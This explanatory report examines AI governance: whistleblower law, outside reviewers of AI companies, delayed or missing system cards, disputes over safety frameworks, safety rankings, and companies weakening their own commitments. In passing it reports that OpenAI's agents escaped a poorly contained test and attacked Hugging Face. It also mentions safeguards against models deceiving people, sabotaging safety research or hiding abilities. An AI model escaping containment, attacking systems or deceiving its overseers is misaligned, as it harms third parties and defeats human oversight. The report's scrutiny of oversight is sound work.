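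SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and sees an unauthorised test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee must also report to the right person, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. SB 53 does not mention journalists or researchers at other organisations, so it would do little for someone who gave confidential information to an outside evaluator, even out of concern for safety.

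The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 deny leaking anything. After losing their jobs, they sent an open letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A clear way to reach the board's committee before they were dismissed would have been more useful to them and to the committee, which has few other ways to learn what managers leave out.

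A policy Anthropic published in March 2026 lets employees ask informally whether something might breach its Responsible Scaling Policy. This small change is probably useful, because employees who are unsure of the rules may ask a question long before they would accuse a colleague. The European Union's whistleblower protections have also covered breaches of its AI law since August 2026.

### Four questions for each reviewer

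The table judges the main arrangements by their terms on paper.

| Reviewer | Who pays? | What can it see? | Can it say no? | Who learns if the company ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Staff reports on capabilities and safeguards | No | The board's safety committee, if someone tells it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit, using resources the company must provide | What managers supply and what it asks for | Yes, for releases | Perhaps the two attorneys general |
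| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Members have no shares in Anthropic | Briefings and Risk Reports | Only when marginal risk is part of the justification | The directors it appoints |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Much of what Anthropic's risk staff see | No | The public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Terms not public | Selected models, records and staff | No | The public, after redactions |
| California's officials | Taxpayers | Summaries and incident reports | No, but they can seek fines | The attorney general |
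| European Commission | Taxpayers | Documents, and the model on request | Yes, once the model is on the market | The courts |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably the company | Whatever the company agrees to | No | Nobody has to be told |

METR's researchers can spend every day reading Anthropic's records but cannot stop a launch. OpenAI's committee can, but it meets part-time and hears mostly from managers. OpenAI could easily combine the two strengths by having its outside assessors report directly to the committee before each major decision. The committee could then ask them whether a manager's account was complete.

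Managers can also change company rules more easily than laws. OpenAI's leaders cannot remove the committee's power over releases without dealing with two attorneys general. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its policy four times between February and May 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside review, but the company can reverse them just as quickly.

### The objection to outside vetoes

A veto held by outsiders could slow useful research and expose trade secrets. OpenAI's stricter rules give some idea of the delays and extra computing that safety controls can require. The training pause after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks, and a second halt in September lasted 11 days. Many tests also had to wait for safer computing environments. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier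 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

No outside reviewer ordered either pause. The losses came from repairing weak safeguards, and OpenAI would have had to do much of the same work if a reviewer had demanded it in June, before the attack. A veto also makes projects wait for an answer and blocks good ones that reviewers wrongly refuse. Those losses can be large, as the long waits at the veterans' clinics show, and they can affect safety research too. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the new environments, which suggests that the pause had delayed some of that work.

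A deadline would limit delays. For example, a reviewer might have five working days to decide on a training run, and the board's committee would decide if the reviewer didn't answer in time. Treating silence as approval would be a mistake, because a manager could then get past the reviewer by sending more documents than the reviewer could read before the deadline.

Competition makes a delay more harmful to a company, since a rival may not have to wait. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI suggested that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. The article *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that each company would then know what its rivals had to do, but that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or how to pass the check. Reviewers cannot enforce the proposal until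 both are settled.

The worry about secrets applies more to access and publication than to the veto, because a reviewer can refuse a model without publishing anything about its design. Government reviewers might also be easier to bind to secrecy than a changing group of private firms. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. That would depend on the government hiring people who understand the models and on politicians not interfering with their findings.

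Model architecture is the hardest information to share with outside evaluators. Anthropic tells its staff not to share it with METR because of the high risk of a leak, and a leaked design could help every competitor. But the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been warning about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to follow. An evaluator who cannot see the design might notice this problem only after the company has trained the model. As a compromise, the company could let a few evaluators examine the design on its premises and publish only whether monitors could still follow the model's reasoning.

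## How far AI companies have kept their published safety commitments

Outsiders can check some of AI companies' safety promises by comparing dates. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on their significant new models, including safety test results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

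### Comparing a promise with a release

To check whether a company kept a safety commitment, an outsider needs a release that the commitment covers and a dated record of what the company published, because the wording that counts is the one in force on the day of the release. That wording can be hard to establish. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and the companies' explanations of each revision. In nine cases, a company had replaced a file with a changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the nine changes were material.

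The date of a release can also be disputed, because companies often call a new model "experimental" or a "preview". The table counts from the first day people outside the company have access to a model, because they can misuse it from then on. Google and xAI call their system cards model cards.

| Model | First public access | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
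| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Not applicable |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | System card, same day | None |

### Late and missing system cards

On 2 April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published one. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

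Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. It published a longer report in June, about three months after the public first had access to the model. Under this timetable, Google could keep a model in preview indefinitely, with any number of users, without publishing the full report.

In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Fortune (2025). The company replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes a programme that gave outside groups access to a preview version for "a number of weeks". These groups did not test the final version. The preview was labelled 05-06, for 6 May, so their tests came too late to influence the March release.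 The dates do not show whether Google's own staff or the government's testers found problems earlier.

OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking the White House promise, which covered only models more powerful overall than any then available. But OpenAI also said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. If the developer alone decides which models are at the frontier, it can excuse itself from reporting on a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. A short explanation of why GPT-4.1 posed no new risk would have given outsiders something to check.

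OpenAI had published system cards late before. The card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, came out weeks after the product, and GPT-4o's came out about three months after the model.

xAI had the weakest record of the three companies. It had signed the Seoul commitments but published only a draft framework by February 2025, and it then missed its own deadline for a final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The final framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated 20 August. For six weeks, therefore, the public was using xAI's latest model while the company's rules for judging its risks were still a draft.

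xAI apparently broke the final rules almost immediately. According to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, company documents showed that its next release, Grok Code Fast 1, violated the framework's terms. A forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, had already argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk. A company that writes undemanding rules for itself has less excuse for breaking them.

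### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on time, but there was a dispute over whether the company had put the right safeguards in place. The model was OpenAI's first release to be treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the company's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of such a model without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had measures against misuse, including automated monitoring and a scheme that limited the most advanced capabilities to trusted users.

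The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework also required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release. It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company had concluded the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified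 it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project also doubted the finding on autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It also wrote in its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but was treating it as High as a precaution. It could have taken the same precaution over autonomy, though that would have meant adding safeguards or delaying the release.

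Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company should have clarified the rule before it had a model waiting for release. A company that interprets an unclear rule on launch day has a reason to choose the reading that allows the launch.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February 2026 that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A regulator would therefore have little precedent to follow.

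### Studies of the Seoul and White House promises

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories, and twelve developers had published frameworks by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one. The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test soon after the February deadline and found that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet at least one part of the promise.

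The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold set in advance. Outsiders can check this only if the threshold is clear. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. None scored 25% or more for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure severity.

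These scores are low partly because the standard is high. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. The study also measures what companies promised, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Because the scores depend on disclosure, some companies may have had good security that they did not describe. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, but its high score shows that a company can break or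 narrow one promise while keeping most of the others.

These scores don't show how long companies spent testing their models before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that outside testers with short access can find obvious weaknesses but cannot design thorough tests or draw out everything a model can do. Short access suits companies because it fits their release deadlines, while longer access takes up staff time and may delay a launch. The paper does not measure how much time testers got. Google disclosed more than many companies do when it reported a "number of weeks" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that figure is too vague to compare with the one week that OpenAI's own staff had for GPT-4o.

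### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity), governance, and information sharing.

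The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies. Each expert covered the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score, on a scale where A is 4.0 and C is 2.0.

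| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. Scores appear to be rounded down, so OpenAI, at 2.28, missed a C+ by about 0.02. It had received a C+ in the previous edition, and a slightly more generous reviewer could have prevented the apparent decline. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large to be explained by rounding or one reviewer's generosity.

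The index also rewards openness, because the reviewers can grade only what they can see. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. A few indicators partly measure a company's relations with the institute, such as whether the company answered the survey or endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could do neither and still test its models carefully.

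The index panel judged companies against its own idea of good practice, so a grade does not show whether a company kept its promises. A company that promised almost nothing and kept its word would still fail. The scores also don't certify that a given model is safe in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. OpenAI came first in risk assessment for its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of those tests, which the company had contained poorly, and attacked Hugging Face.

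### Promises that companies changed

A company can avoid breaking a safety commitment by revising it first. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had established a durable replacement.

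Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that pledge, and Anthropic would hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may end up with the most powerful AI, and the world may be no safer.

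This argument has some force, because in Fudenberg and Koh's race model a firm that slows down alone can lose its lead. But restraint can last if each firm expects it of the other, and a public pledge is one of the few ways to create that expectation. The old pledge was also most useful under competition, when managers would be most tempted to go ahead. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead gives little protection against commercial pressure, because a company with such a lead is under less of it.

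OpenAI made a narrower change in April 2025, when it added the clause that lets it relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use another model that has none. This argument is more convincing for misuse than for a model that escapes its developer's control, since a second uncontrolled model would add to the danger whatever the first one did.

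Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if each measures its risk against its competitors. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this process but does not stop it, because OpenAI can keep lowering its safeguards as long as the least careful developer does the same and OpenAI remains slightly safer. OpenAI has at least promised to announce any such change, so outsiders can watch for an announcement.

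Companies make many smaller changes that get less attention. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Three quarters of them weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. For example, Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It later changed the threshold to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

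The companies also added 173 commitments. If all of these count as improvements, slightly less than half of all the changes weakened existing commitments.

When companies published explanations of their changes, they left out 30% of the changes and described another 34% too vaguely for readers to tell what had changed or in which direction. They omitted or vaguely described 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. Companies may have hidden bad news, or staff who were proud of a new safeguard may have been more likely to remember to mention it. Zhu makes no claim about their motives.

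Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that shows every edit, but it did not do so for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments but did not mention, among other changes, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI listed twelve changes to its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 but did not mention that a commitment to enable outside research and government access had become optional.

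Zhu used Anthropic's model Claude to help classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently. Using Claude was awkward because the study included Anthropic, but there is no obvious sign that it favoured the company. The study classified 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 as weakenings. When other Claude models classified explanations as clear or vague, their results differed fairly often, so the total share of poorly explained changes is less certain than the share that companies left out.

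### What happened before the release

Public records show when a company published a document, but seldom when it ran the tests. If Google's account is accurate, it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release and only its documentation was late. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of the release, but the timing does not show when its leaders chose the release date or whether anyone objected. Outsiders learned about the compressed schedule for GPT-4o from staff who talked to reporters, and could not have learned about it from the system card.

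Requiring a system card on launch day would make it easier to punish companies that publish late, but it could also lead a hurried team to write up unfinished tests. To reduce this risk, the card could list which version of the model each group tested, when the tests began and ended, and when managers set the launch date. Outsiders could then see whether the company had time to act on a bad result. They would still learn nothing about unreleased models, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, unless companies also had to publish cards for models they use internally.
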